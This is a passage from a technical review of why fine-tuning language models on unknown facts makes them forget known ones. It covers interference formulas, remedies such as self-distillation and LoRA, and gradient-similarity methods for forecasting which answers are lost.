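ΔW = η (u_{a_j} − ū_j) k_jᵀ

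Here ū_j is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives those answers. The bracket is the residual with its sign reversed, expressed in answer directions. The step therefore changes the table in the same way that the original facts built it, by adding an answer direction multiplied by a subject direction. For a held-out subject h, the result is

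change in s_y(h) = η × [u_y · (u_{a_j} − ū_j)] × ρ_jh, where ρ_jh = k_j · k_h

The answer term, in square brackets, determines which answers rise and which fall, and the overlap ρ_jh determines how strongly this affects h. This is the one-step formula, where the coupling is simply the overlap of the two subjects multiplied by the dot products between answers.

To add up M new facts, they assume that the answer directions are random in a space of d dimensions. Two random directions of length one have a dot product that averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. A step toward Greece for one town therefore also nudges Italy and Spain a little, up or down at random. Over many facts, these nudges behave like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the sum of the squared steps. The variance of the random part of a score's change is at most

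C × η² × S_h ÷ d, where S_h = ρ_1h² + ρ_2h² + … + ρ_Mh²

C is a constant. The model loses the old fact when some rival answer gains more on the right answer than the right answer's original lead, m_h. The chance of this is approximately

g( m_h ÷ (η √(S_h ÷ d)) )

where g is a function that falls as the quantity in brackets grows. More new facts, more similar new facts and a thinner original lead all make the loss more likely.

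As a made-up example of how these combine, suppose each new fact randomly raises or lowers one rival's logit relative to the right answer's by 0.05 times the overlap, and that g follows a bell curve.

| New facts | Average squared overlap | Typical total shift | Chance of loss, lead of 1 logit | Lead of 2 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.1 logits | 19% | 4% | under 0.1% |
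| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 11 logits | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 1.1 logits | 19% | 4% | under 0.1% |

A hundred times as many facts cause the same damage if their squared overlap is a hundred times smaller. With enough similar facts, even a large lead offers little protection.

The account predicts which cases will show larger effects, but not how large the effects will be. The variance formula gives an upper limit, and Kaplan's team call the bell-curve step heuristic and use it only to rank cases. The derivation also adds up single small steps from the starting weights and assumes that the subject directions stay fixed, which the team's own measurements contradict. In the middle layer of Qwen, they measured how far the representations of held-out subjects had turned, as one minus the cosine between the current and starting representations. This reached about 0.05 in the first pass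 whatever the names. It stayed there with identifiers but rose to 0.11 with city-like names, which did the most damage.

Results on facts the model knew less firmly give some support to the part of the formula about the original lead. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown questions fell by about 21 points, from 64 to 43 per cent, compared with 13 points on HighlyKnown questions. In the two larger models, it fell by 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown questions and 11 to 12 on HighlyKnown ones. The correct answers to MaybeKnown questions presumably had smaller leads, since the model gave them under some prompts but not others.

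WeaklyKnown questions showed the opposite pattern. Before fine-tuning, the model answered about 15 to 17 per cent of them correctly. Training on known facts alone cut this to 4 or 5 per cent, while adding the unknown facts left it at about 14 per cent. The account does not cover these questions, because it describes how a correct fact stops being the model's top answer, and these facts never were.

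### A cosine of 0.45 is not small

Random identifiers did little harm, but their average cosine with real cities was 0.45. If this cosine is the overlap in the formula, a million identifiers should have done much more damage than 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers give S_h a value of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, while the city-like names can't give more than 10,000, even with a cosine of 1 throughout. But the identifiers caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names.

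Measuring the overlap in a different layer would rescue the prediction only if the identifiers' overlap there were less than about a tenth of that of the city-like names. A likelier reason is that most of the 0.45 is a part that all subjects have in common. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, build this into a small associative memory. Each subject has the direction

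k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

where μ is the same for every subject and e_i is random and specific to one. Two unrelated subjects then have a cosine of about α. With α at 0.45, an identifier would have a cosine of 0.45 with Milan while having nothing in particular to do with Milan.

Training updates to the shared part affect every subject equally, so only their total matters. When the training answers are spread evenly across countries, these updates cancel once the model's average guess matches that spread, by the same arithmetic that sets a default guess. After that, only updates to the parts specific to each city still affect cities differently.

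The derivation misses this cancellation because it assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these answers is the answer to the held-out question. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate both assumptions. With about 200 countries, a million towns repeat each country about 5,000 times. They argue that the upper bound on the variance still rises with S_h, but with a larger constant. That is true, but when all the overlaps are equal and the answers are balanced, the actual change is zero however large S_h becomes.

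If identifiers have only the shared part in common with real cities, removing that part from the graded results leaves city-like names with a specific overlap of (0.71 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45), or 0.47.

| Names of the places | Specific overlap | Its square | Loss beyond that of identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.7 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.35 | 0.12 | 5.1 points |
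| City-like | 0.47 | 0.22 | 8.2 points |

The extra losses grow roughly with the square of the specific overlap. This is only an illustration, since it uses three rows and a baseline chosen after seeing the data, but it suggests that the raw cosine orders the four kinds correctly because it rises with the specific overlap.

Earlier work on knowledge editing, which changes single facts by altering a model's weights directly, arrived at a similar correction. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive a formula for the damage to an old fact. It is a sum over all the edits, where each term is the size of the edit times the overlap between the edited subject and the old fact's subject. They measure the overlap after whitening, which rescales the model's internal space so that no direction is used more heavily than any other. This shrinks whatever all the subjects share.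 In GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and three generations of Llama, the whitened overlaps between unrelated facts clustered around an average of zero, with a few large values. Facts overlapped less in larger models.

The whitening comes from the editing formula, which chooses each weight change to preserve existing facts. Gradient descent has no such term, so whitened overlap may not be the right way to predict the effects of fine-tuning. It does show that a few close neighbours can account for most of S_h, and an average cosine over 5,000 names does not show this. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports an extreme case. When the editing method MEMIT changed two facts about the same subject in GPT-J, the subject's two directions had a cosine near 1, and the first edit survived much less often than when the facts concerned different subjects.

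### Other differences between Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Identifiers differ from city-like names in more than overlap, because they all begin with "Loc_", which no real city name does. The model could learn a separate rule for strings with this prefix, and that rule would hardly ever apply to Milan. The habit explanation could therefore still hold, if the habit is to invent a country only for strings that look like database codes.

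The graded names answer part of this objection, since the intermediate kinds are city-like names with a few foreign tokens and the loss still rises step by step. But the replacements make a name less like a city and also leave fewer tokens that occur in real city names, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The city-like names consist entirely of such tokens, and Dang and colleagues found that the damage from unknown facts followed shared wording more closely than shared meaning. The city-like names, which Kaplan's team call "semantic", might therefore do harm through their spelling.

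Training text could separate a place name's meaning from its spelling by introducing cities whose names are built from the tokens of non-places, or by giving a name that is spelled like a place, such as Bergadena, to a chemical compound.

### Which wrong answers replace the right ones

All the losses above are counts of lost answers, so they give no evidence about reused answers or default guesses.

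The derivation does contain a prediction about the wrong answers. Apart from the random nudges, the score of answer y for held-out subject h has a systematic change:

η × the sum over new facts j of (t_jy − p_jy) × ρ_jh

Here t_jy is 1 if y is the target for fact j and 0 otherwise, and p_jy is the probability that the model gives y for that fact. Training makes the model more likely to give the answers taught for similar names, which would lead it to reuse them, and less likely to give the answers it used to guess for those names. If the model guesses that many invented Italian-sounding places are in Italy and training places them elsewhere, it also becomes less likely to place real Italian cities in Italy.

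The random nudges can raise any answer, including one that no training question taught. The short formula with g includes only these nudges, on the assumption that the systematic change is small. So the version of the account that ranks the losses does not include reuse.

In the runs with random country labels, counting how many of the lost cities received one of the random codes would measure reuse almost directly. No untrained model would place Milan in a random code, so every such answer would have to come from training. The 41-point loss in these runs shows that forgetting can occur even when the new answers are not plausible answers to the old question and were not right for any of the old facts.

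Palit and colleagues explain more about the wrong answers, but only for their small network. They teach it old facts whose answers lie in two halves of a vocabulary, then train it on new facts whose answers all come from one half. The network first loses the old facts whose answers are in the other half, because every subject moves in a common direction that favours the most common answers among the new facts. Later, each old subject drifts toward the answers of the new facts whose subjects overlap most with it. This later drift is the reuse that the overlap account suggests. The early loss resembles a default guess spreading to subjects the network knew.

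In Qwen, two of Kaplan's measurements fit poorly with the idea that a real city comes to look like an invented one. After training on city-like names, the representations of held-out subjects moved away from those of the invented places, and the average cosine similarity between them fell by 0.09. The most likely answer tokens for an invented place and a real place in the same country also overlapped less, with about 45 per cent in common before training and 17 per cent afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues read this separation as a sign of interference, in which the new names push the old ones aside. But they also count as interference a rising correlation between the fine-tuned model's ranking of answers for invented places and the original model's ranking for real ones, which they describe as convergence. Because both convergence and divergence would confirm this explanation, it needs a sharper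 test. The averages also don't rule out reuse by a minority of cities.

### Remedies as tests of the explanation

Of the remedies that kept the new facts, self-distillation was the most effective. Kaplan and colleagues train the model on known facts for one pass and freeze a copy of it, which they call the teacher. They then continue training the model on the full training set, with an added loss term that penalizes moving its predicted probabilities away from the teacher's. The penalty applies only to the training questions, since the method has no access to the held-out ones.

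They compared it with methods that limit changes to the weights, on the set of 16,000 real questions, with the best setting for each:

| Method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out questions right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
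| Elastic weight consolidation, with larger penalties on weights that matter more to known answers | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

From its peak of 93 per cent, accuracy fell about 2 points with self-distillation and 10 to 13 points with the weight-based methods. Stronger weight penalties preserved more old facts only by limiting how many new ones the model learned. At a high setting, elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9 per cent, but the model learned only 44 per cent of the unknown facts. On 10,000 city-like names, the penalty for moving away from earlier weights left the drop in accuracy near 10 points, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, while self-distillation cut it to about 3.

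In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, a LoRA model copied far less from its training data than a fully fine-tuned one. The LoRA model in this table learned the unknown facts as completely as the fully fine-tuned model and lost only about 5 points fewer. This supports the suspicion that Ghosh's LoRA model may simply have learned less.

Kaplan's team argue that weight penalties fail because they restrict all changes alike, regardless of which old facts overlap with the new ones. Self-distillation, they argue, acts on the answer scores, where the interference appears. They found that the self-distillation penalty works just as well when it covers only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05 per cent of the vocabulary, but doesn't help at all when it covers 76 random tokens.

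Self-distillation could work for a simpler reason, even if overlap plays no role. With equal weight on both terms, the two residuals cancel when the model's probabilities are midway between the target and the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives Bergadena probabilities of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for Greece, Italy and Spain and the target is Greece, the residuals cancel at (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Greece is now the top answer, so the fact counts as learned. This requires Greece to gain 2.4 logits on Italy, whereas reaching a probability of 0.99 would require 6.8. At the temperature setting that Kaplan's team used, which sharpens the probabilities before comparing them, the balance point for Greece is about 0.6.

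Self-distillation may protect the model's knowledge of Milan largely because it pushes the model only about a third as hard on Bergadena. The 76-token result is consistent with this, since the most likely tokens include the countries. A fair control would train without a teacher on targets softened to the same degree, or stop training on each fact as soon as its answer becomes the most likely one.

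Freezing part of the model tests whether forgetting depends on learning the new facts at all. When Kaplan's team updated only the attention layers of the small Qwen model, the model learned 1 per cent of the unknown facts and correctly answered 94.6 per cent of the known training questions and 93.1 per cent of the held-out ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same results as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned 94.1 per cent of the unknown facts but answered only 78.2 per cent of the held-out questions correctly. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between.

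This is further evidence against the habit explanation, because repeatedly training the attention-only model to answer 8,000 questions it didn't know caused very little forgetting. The result doesn't help to choose between the capacity and overlap explanations, since a model that learns no new facts needs neither more storage nor new associations. The method didn't carry over to the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training the whole attention block still caused forgetting in those models, so Kaplan's team had to train only one of the four weight matrices in each attention layer.

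They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction set that Sun and colleagues used. A larger Llama model picked out the facts in the examples and wrote questions about them, and the test used 229 questions that Qwen already answered well. None of this information went into the training. To check that the model still learned to follow instructions, they had a judge model compare its responses to 200 instructions with reference responses. Before fine-tuning, the judge preferred the model's response 38 to 40 per cent of the time.

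| Training on Alpaca | Test questions right at the start | Highest | After five passes | Responses preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 86.9% | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The order matches the earlier experiments, but the losses are small. Kaplan and colleagues measure them from the highest accuracy in any of the three runs, 86.9 per cent, so ordinary fine-tuning loses 7.4 points, or 17 questions. Compared with the starting model, it loses 2.6 points, or 6 of the 229 questions. The judge's scores vary by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation did no visible harm to instruction-following, while training only the attention layers may have harmed it slightly.

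### Losses on other kinds of question

Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts lowered its accuracy by up to 6 points even on relations that were absent from training. Training on facts about birthplaces and capitals hurt answers about founders and authors, which similarity between names can't easily explain.

The shared part of the subject directions might cause forgetting if the new answers are unbalanced. In Kaplan's runs, the targets were balanced among countries, so the shared pushes cancelled for questions about countries. They wouldn't cancel for a question about a founder, because every new answer was a country. Palit and colleagues found this dependence in their small network. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the network forgot its old facts only gradually. When they came from one half, recall of facts whose answers were in the other half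 collapsed and then partly recovered, although the network never saw those facts again.

The network still stored the old facts when recall was at its lowest, since undoing the part of the weight change that acted on the shared direction restored almost all of them. Recall also recovered with further training because the network's normalisation layer holds every internal state at a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, it leaves less of that length for the part that identifies each subject, and once the new facts depend on that part, training reverses the shift. Palit and colleagues also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. Without that removal, recall in their model recovered only when the names in the new facts gave no clue to their answers.

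The timing of a shared shift doesn't match Gekhman's result, however. Such a shift comes early and partly reverses, as in the collapse Zucchet and colleagues saw within a few hundred steps. Gekhman's models lost accuracy on the untrained relations gradually, as they fitted the unknown facts, with no sign of recovery. Weak coupling between all short questions fits that pattern better.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) gives a rough measure of how relatedness matters by comparing a model's representations of old subjects before and after fine-tuning on synthetic facts. The representations changed very little, and less for relations unrelated to the new facts than for related ones. This fits a small effect that weakens as relatedness decreases but doesn't quite reach zero. Training on Kaplan's city-like towns and testing on well-known founders, authors and spouses would show how far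 the effect reaches. Repeating the test with random identifiers would show how much of it depends on the names.

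## Gradient similarity as a forecast of which answers change

The forecasts so far mostly rank training data. The overlap that Kaplan and colleagues measured ranked four kinds of invented names, the keyword's probability in Sun's experiments ranked texts, and Chen's projection difference ranked datasets. A developer who wants to know whether Milan is at more risk than Madrid needs a quantity that differs between test questions, such as coupling. Computing the whole table K is infeasible for a language model, but forecasting particular answers doesn't require it.

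### One gradient per question

For a single answer, the one-step formula reduces to a dot product of two gradients. Take Italy as the answer to the Milan question. The row of A(o) · J(o) that belongs to Italy is the gradient of Italy's log-probability, and J(u)ᵀ · G(u) is the gradient of the loss on the training question. Therefore

change in log π(Italy) for Milan = −η × (gradient of log π(Italy) for Milan) · (gradient of the loss for Bergadena) + terms of order η²

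Backpropagation, the algorithm that training itself uses, computes each gradient in one pass through the model. An answer of several tokens also needs only one pass, because its log-probability is a single number. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. At the starting weights, compute the gradient of the loss for the training question with its target answer.
2. For each test question, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the answer to watch, which for lost answers is the correct one.
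3. Take the dot product of the two gradients, or divide it by the lengths of both to get their cosine.
4. Sort the test questions by the result.

For a whole training set, the developer can add up the training gradients first, so each test question still needs only one dot product.

In the Bergadena illustration, the residual is (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3), and the matching list for Italy on the Milan question is (−0.11, 0.21, −0.11). Their dot product is 0.19. Multiplying it by the overlap of 0.7 gives 0.13, so Italy's log-probability falls by 0.13, as the full formula predicted. The same calculation for Volos, the town that the model already places in Greece, shows what the cosine leaves out:

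| Training question | Predicted change in Italy's log-probability for Milan | Cosine of the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Bergadena → Greece, unknown | −0.134 | 0.46 |
| Volos → Greece, known | −0.007 | 0.42 |

The unknown town does 20 times as much damage, but the cosines are almost equal. The cosine divides by the length of the training gradient, which removes the size of the residual, the main difference between known and unknown facts. A cosine can still rank test questions for one fixed training question, though it also leaves out the length of each test gradient.

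It's better to forecast lost answers with the gradient of the correct answer's lead over its rival. For Milan, the dot product predicts that Italy's lead of 2 logits over Greece will fall by 1.05 in one step. If every step reduced the lead by that much, the answer would flip at the second step. In the illustration it flips at the third, because the residual for Bergadena shrinks as the model learns the new fact. Even with a constant K, a forecast from the starting weights exaggerates the effect of later steps.

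### Cost and shortcuts

Computing one gradient takes about as much computation as training on one question, but storing many gradients is difficult. For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient has 7 billion entries and takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing one for each of Kaplan's 16,000 training questions would take about 450 terabytes. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) rejects gradient products as a forecasting method partly because they are inefficient to compute.

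One way to save storage is to avoid computing gradients for the test prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the paper on models that refuse harmless requests, computes a gradient for the training prompt, adds a small multiple of it to the weights, and records the logits for the test prompt. It then subtracts the same amount and records them again. The difference between the logits, divided by the size of the change, gives a column of K.

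The paper also shrinks the problem by using only the first token of the answer, the most likely tokens in the vocabulary, and the weights of the last few layers and the output layer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which compares examples of insecure code, uses only one layer, the final attention projection, but this still leaves more than 26 million values per example. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) compresses the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which approximately preserves their dot products.

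Some of these shortcuts work poorly for facts. The first token often determines whether a response is a refusal, but not whether "Jim" continues as Henson or Carrey. In the earlier Superman example, more than half of the gain came from the second word. Restricting the gradient to an attention layer is also risky, since Kaplan's small Qwen model learned new facts almost entirely through its feed-forward layers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports the overall size of K, which has no sign and so can't show whether Italy becomes a more or less likely answer for Milan.

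Overlap is the shortcut that takes the least compute, because it requires no gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) tested a version of it on Llama 2 7B with 500 pairs of sentences and found that the cosine between the sentences' input embeddings correlated poorly with the cosine between their gradients. This result raises doubts about Kaplan's measure but doesn't refute it, because that measure uses last-layer representations. These reflect everything the model has computed about a name and may track gradients better than input embeddings do.

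*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that computing K for the weights trained in three layers took much less time than ten passes of fine-tuning, so computing time need not be an obstacle for small jobs.

### Edited facts and their neighbours

The most direct test of gradient cosine similarity on factual answers is *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studies when a change to one fact carries over to related facts. For example, if an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the model should also answer that he speaks Arabic. The experiments used the knowledge-editing methods ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, with questions from the public test set RippleEdits.

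For each pair of facts, they computed GradSim, the cosine between the gradient of the probability of the edited question's old answer (United States) and the gradient of the probability of the related question's old answer (English). After the edit, they sampled 50 answers to the related question and counted how many contained the new correct answer. They also measured how much that answer's log-probability had risen, both in absolute terms and relative to the rise for the edited fact.

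GradSim correlated positively with all three measures for both models and both editing methods, with a highest Pearson correlation of 0.85. The points form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim is uncorrelated with the measure within each one, so 0.85 probably overstates how well GradSim ranks individual questions.

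GradSim measures whether two pieces of existing knowledge depend on the same weights in the same way, which isn't quite the quantity in the one-step formula. It compares the gradients of two old answers, while the edit makes a new answer more likely, and because it is a cosine, it ignores the residual.

Three kinds of failure show what the cosine can and can't forecast:

| Question after the edit to Syria | What the model did | GradSim |
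|---|---|---|
| Which country is he *not* a citizen of? | Still answered Syria | Very high |
| Which language does he speak? | Often answered Syria instead of Arabic | Higher for Syria than for Arabic |
| The edited fact in another language | Mostly failed to give the new answer | Near zero |

The abstract links all three failures to very low GradSim, but the measured GradSim for negated questions was high. GradSim forecast the result correctly there, since the two questions had similar gradients and the answer carried over when it should not have. This resembles Dang and colleagues' finding that the damage from unknown facts followed shared wording even when the meaning was reversed.

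The language question is the most relevant case to hallucination because Syria is a reused answer there. For that question, Qin and colleagues computed the gradient for each candidate answer, and the wrong candidate had the higher similarity. A forecast of reuse should likewise use the gradient of the trained answer on each test question instead of the gradient of the correct answer.

GradSim did worse on facts unrelated to the edit. It had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's log-probability on the two sets of RippleEdits questions whose answers should stay the same after an edit. Qin and colleagues take this to confirm that GradSim matters only where knowledge should change. But a forecast of lost answers has to work on questions like these, because an answer can be lost only if it is still correct. An edit makes the old answer to the edited question less likely, so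 one would expect it also to lower the probability of other answers with similar gradients, which should have produced a correlation. The edits may have changed these answers too little for any forecast to work, because ROME and MEMIT are designed to leave other facts unchanged.

Editing one fact also differs from fine-tuning on thousands. An editing method computes a change to selected weights, while fine-tuning takes many gradient steps that can affect the whole network. The effects of thousands of new facts on the answer to a test question can add up or cancel, so the question's gradient similarity to any one fact is a poor predictor of the total effect.

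### Similar gradients from similar answer formats

Two questions' gradients may have a high cosine similarity because their answers share a format, even if the facts are unrelated. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared gradients across benchmarks and found high similarity between datasets with the same answer format and almost none between datasets with different formats. The pattern held across several model sizes and families, and at different stages of training.

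The same paper examined which training examples LESS selects. LESS is a method that uses gradient similarity to choose training data for a target task. For MMLU, whose answers are letters, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For TydiQA, whose answers are short, examples with short answers were 1.9 times as common.

This suits the one-step formula, because early in fine-tuning much of the residual comes from the form of the answer. But it limits the forecast for factual questions. Questions about capitals, founders and spouses all have short answers, so their gradients could look alike even if learning a capital doesn't affect recall of a founder. Kaplan's cosines have a similar problem, since even random identifiers had a cosine of 0.45 with real cities.

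Subtracting the average gradient before taking the cosine removes much of this shared part. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* applies a similar correction to its table of similarities. The correction can also hide a real effect, because a training update that affects all questions equally may still change the answers that had the smallest lead over the alternatives.

### Does the order at the start survive training?

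A forecast from the starting weights is useful only if the coupling it measures persists during fine-tuning. In two settings, Ren and Sutherland tested their assumption that relative influence stays stable.

With handwritten digits, they could compute K exactly. They trained a small network for 1,000 passes and computed K after each pass for every pair among 200 probe images, 20 of each digit. Each K is a 10-by-10 table because there are ten possible answers. They reduced each table to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and averaged the norms for each pair of digits.

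Roughly the first 30 passes were messy. After that, the norms still changed a lot, but their order was fairly stable. For example, training on a 4 kept influencing images of a 9 more than images of most other digits. Ren and Sutherland judge the stability of the order from the curves and give no rank correlation.

They compare the last 200 passes, when K changes slowly, to fine-tuning. This comparison is generous because the network had nearly finished learning the digits by then, so its residuals on the training images were small and its weights moved little. Fine-tuning on unknown facts starts with residuals close to their maximum, when K should change most.

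For language models they could compute only a lower bound. Because the size of a product is at most the product of the sizes, the one-step formula implies

η² ‖K‖² ≥ ‖change in log π‖² ÷ (‖A‖² ‖G‖²)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. Everything on the right can be calculated from the model's probabilities before and after training. Ren and Sutherland tracked this bound for 12 of their 14 kinds of response, together with the average change in log-probability, whose sign shows whether a response gains or loses. Both were relatively stable during fine-tuning.

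The lower bound on ‖K‖² can be far below the true value. In the Bergadena illustration, the bound is 0.24 and ‖K‖² is 1.47, six times as large, and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens would widen the gap. K can therefore change while the bound stays stable. The learning curves also use log-probabilities measured 25 updates apart, so each change reflects 100 training examples instead of one. The curves track kinds of response, such as rephrasings and shuffled words, so they can't show whether Milan stays ahead of Madrid.

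*Discern Truth from Falsehood* comes closer to a direct check on language models. It estimated K throughout fine-tuning for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The average coupling between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that look harmful stayed high and fairly constant. But an average over hundreds of pairs can stay constant while the ranking of the individual pairs changes.

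### Why a stable order could be enough

Forecasting which answers are most at risk only requires the order of the couplings to stay the same, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed K. Suppose Bergadena's coupling is 0.7 with Milan, 0.5 with Madrid and 0.1 with a question about a founder. If these later become 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3, Milan's probability calculated from the original values would be badly wrong, but a list of the questions most at risk would still be right.

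However, a stable order for each training question doesn't guarantee a stable order for the whole set. Take two training questions with these couplings, which are invented:

| | Milan | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| First training question | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second training question | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total at the start | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Total after the second question's couplings triple | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The first question always influences Milan more and the second always influences Madrid more, but which city has the larger total changes. With thousands of unknown facts, the forecast therefore also depends on the couplings of different training questions growing at roughly the same rate. The leads matter too, since a question with weak coupling and a small lead can be at more risk than one with strong coupling and a large lead.

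No single order can describe the whole run in one experiment by Palit and colleagues. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped with only one of the sets. As in their small network, recall of the set without overlap collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly eroded, while recall of the overlapping set stayed mostly intact.

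A forecast made from the starting weights would miss the recovery, because training's effect on the other answers reverses partway through. The collapse in the transformers ended when the model had learned the new facts, not after a particular number of steps, so how long a forecast stays accurate may depend on how fast the model learns.

### Forecasting lost facts over a whole run

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, made the most thorough attempt to forecast the loss of individual facts from local measurements. They used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. In one experiment, the model first learned 320 links between invented names and four possible answers, then trained on 128 new links. In the other, the model trained on 256 false statements from the CounterFact dataset while they tracked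 64 true facts it already knew. Each run used LoRA and took 40 steps, or 80 in one follow-up study.

For each protected fact, they measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest of three alternatives. A fact counts as lost if its margin falls below zero. They then choose eight directions in weight space from the gradients of the margins at the starting weights. To measure how a fact responds to a direction, they nudge the weights slightly each way along it, replay the same training batches, and compare the resulting margins.

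At the lowest learning rate, these responses predicted how new small nudges would change the margins, with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 between predicted and measured changes. The correlation was 0.057 for random directions, so the gradients identify directions that matter.

But the forecasts of forgetting that they built on this model failed. They had written down five predictions with criteria for success before testing them on new data, and all five missed. Some missed by more than others:

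| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The probability that the model loses each fact | Average error of 0.060, against a permitted 0.05 |
| Which facts the response model will predict badly | Rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
| How runs from matched starting points will diverge | Right about how much (rank correlation 0.658), wrong about the direction |

The other two concerned how changing the direction of random noise matters and whether the margins alone determine what happens to a model later. The first row shows a near miss, and the second shows a promising ranking that did not replicate.

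Su and Zhang attribute the failures to how far training moves the weights. In the smallest model, they had checked the response model for weight changes of up to 0.08 along the chosen directions. Losing a typical fact requires a change of about 1.4, some 18 times as large. Random variation between batches alone moves the weights by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run leaves the region where the measurements are known to hold, whether or not the model forgets anything.

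The optimiser can shorten the range further. With plain gradient descent, doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect throughout the run. With Adam, which most developers use, this held for only about ten steps. Kaplan's models began to forget known facts only after a thousand steps or more.

One ratio did rank the facts by how likely the model was to lose them. Su and Zhang calculated R, an upper limit on how far a fact's margin could move because its responses change during the run. They divided it by a, the smallest distance between the fact's margin and a boundary just above zero in one reference run. In the test runs, the model never lost any of the 1,436 facts where R was smaller than a. The share of facts lost at least once rose with the ratio and reached 63 per cent where R was at least 16 times a.

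This forecast was computed before the test runs, but not from the starting weights alone. It needs a complete reference run and many replays, which together take as much compute as 38 test runs at the median for runs of 40 steps. It excludes facts that the model lost in the reference run, so it forecasts only whether a different order of batches would make the model lose a fact that it kept in that run. A developer with a finished reference run could already test every fact directly.

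The margin alone may predict much of which answers change. In five of the six conditions where Su and Zhang compared the two methods, ranking facts by their smallest margin in the reference run identified the lost facts better than a more elaborate bound that also used the responses. A test of gradient similarity should therefore also rank answers by their original margin alone, which requires no gradients.

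No published study seems to have computed gradient similarities for thousands of unknown facts at the starting weights and compared them, question by question, with the answers the model later lost.

### Documents that models forget

Jin and Ren ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale, though with documents instead of factual questions. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, whose pretraining data is public, separately on 85 tasks, for 1,000 steps each. They then measured how much the model's loss had risen on about 140,000 passages from its pretraining data, and correlated this with several measures of similarity between task and passage:

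| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| Cosine of final-layer representations | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Product of the two gradients | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| Product of the passage's gradient and the actual weight change | −0.003 | −0.009 |

None of these is useful as a forecast. The last row is the most informative because it uses the actual weight change from fine-tuning. That change already includes any drift in the training gradients, so the only approximation left is that the loss on a passage changes linearly with the weights. Either that approximation fails after 1,000 steps, or the measurement does. Jin and Ren compressed the vectors with a random matrix, which introduces an error that grows with the vectors' lengths and could be larger than the small products between mostly unrelated gradients. They also used a low learning rate,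 so most passages may have changed too little for there to be much to forecast.

Past forgetting predicted future forgetting much better. Jin and Ren arranged the rises in loss in a table with one row per task and one column per passage. Multiplying one number for each task by one number for each passage accounted for more than half of the variation. Much of the forgetting therefore fell on the same passages, whatever the model was learning. Using three numbers per task and three per passage accounted for at least 69 per cent of the variation in the OLMo models, but newer model families needed more numbers.

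To forecast the forgetting caused by fine-tuning on a new task, Jin and Ren measure it on 30 passages after fine-tuning and predict the rest from a table of forgetting in earlier runs on other tasks. For an instruction-tuned model, the method predicted which correct answers it would lose with an F1 score of 58 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The method needs a finished or partly finished run on the new task as well as the earlier runs.

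A forecast made entirely before training can work when it predicts how well a model will learn a whole kind of fact, or relation, rather than which individual answers will change. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* measures how linear each relation is in the starting model and compares this with how well the fine-tuned model generalises on that relation. Across 17 relations, the correlation averaged about 0.87 for ten models, and it held up in each of three repeated fine-tuning runs. The measure uses no gradients, and it gives every question within a relation the same score.
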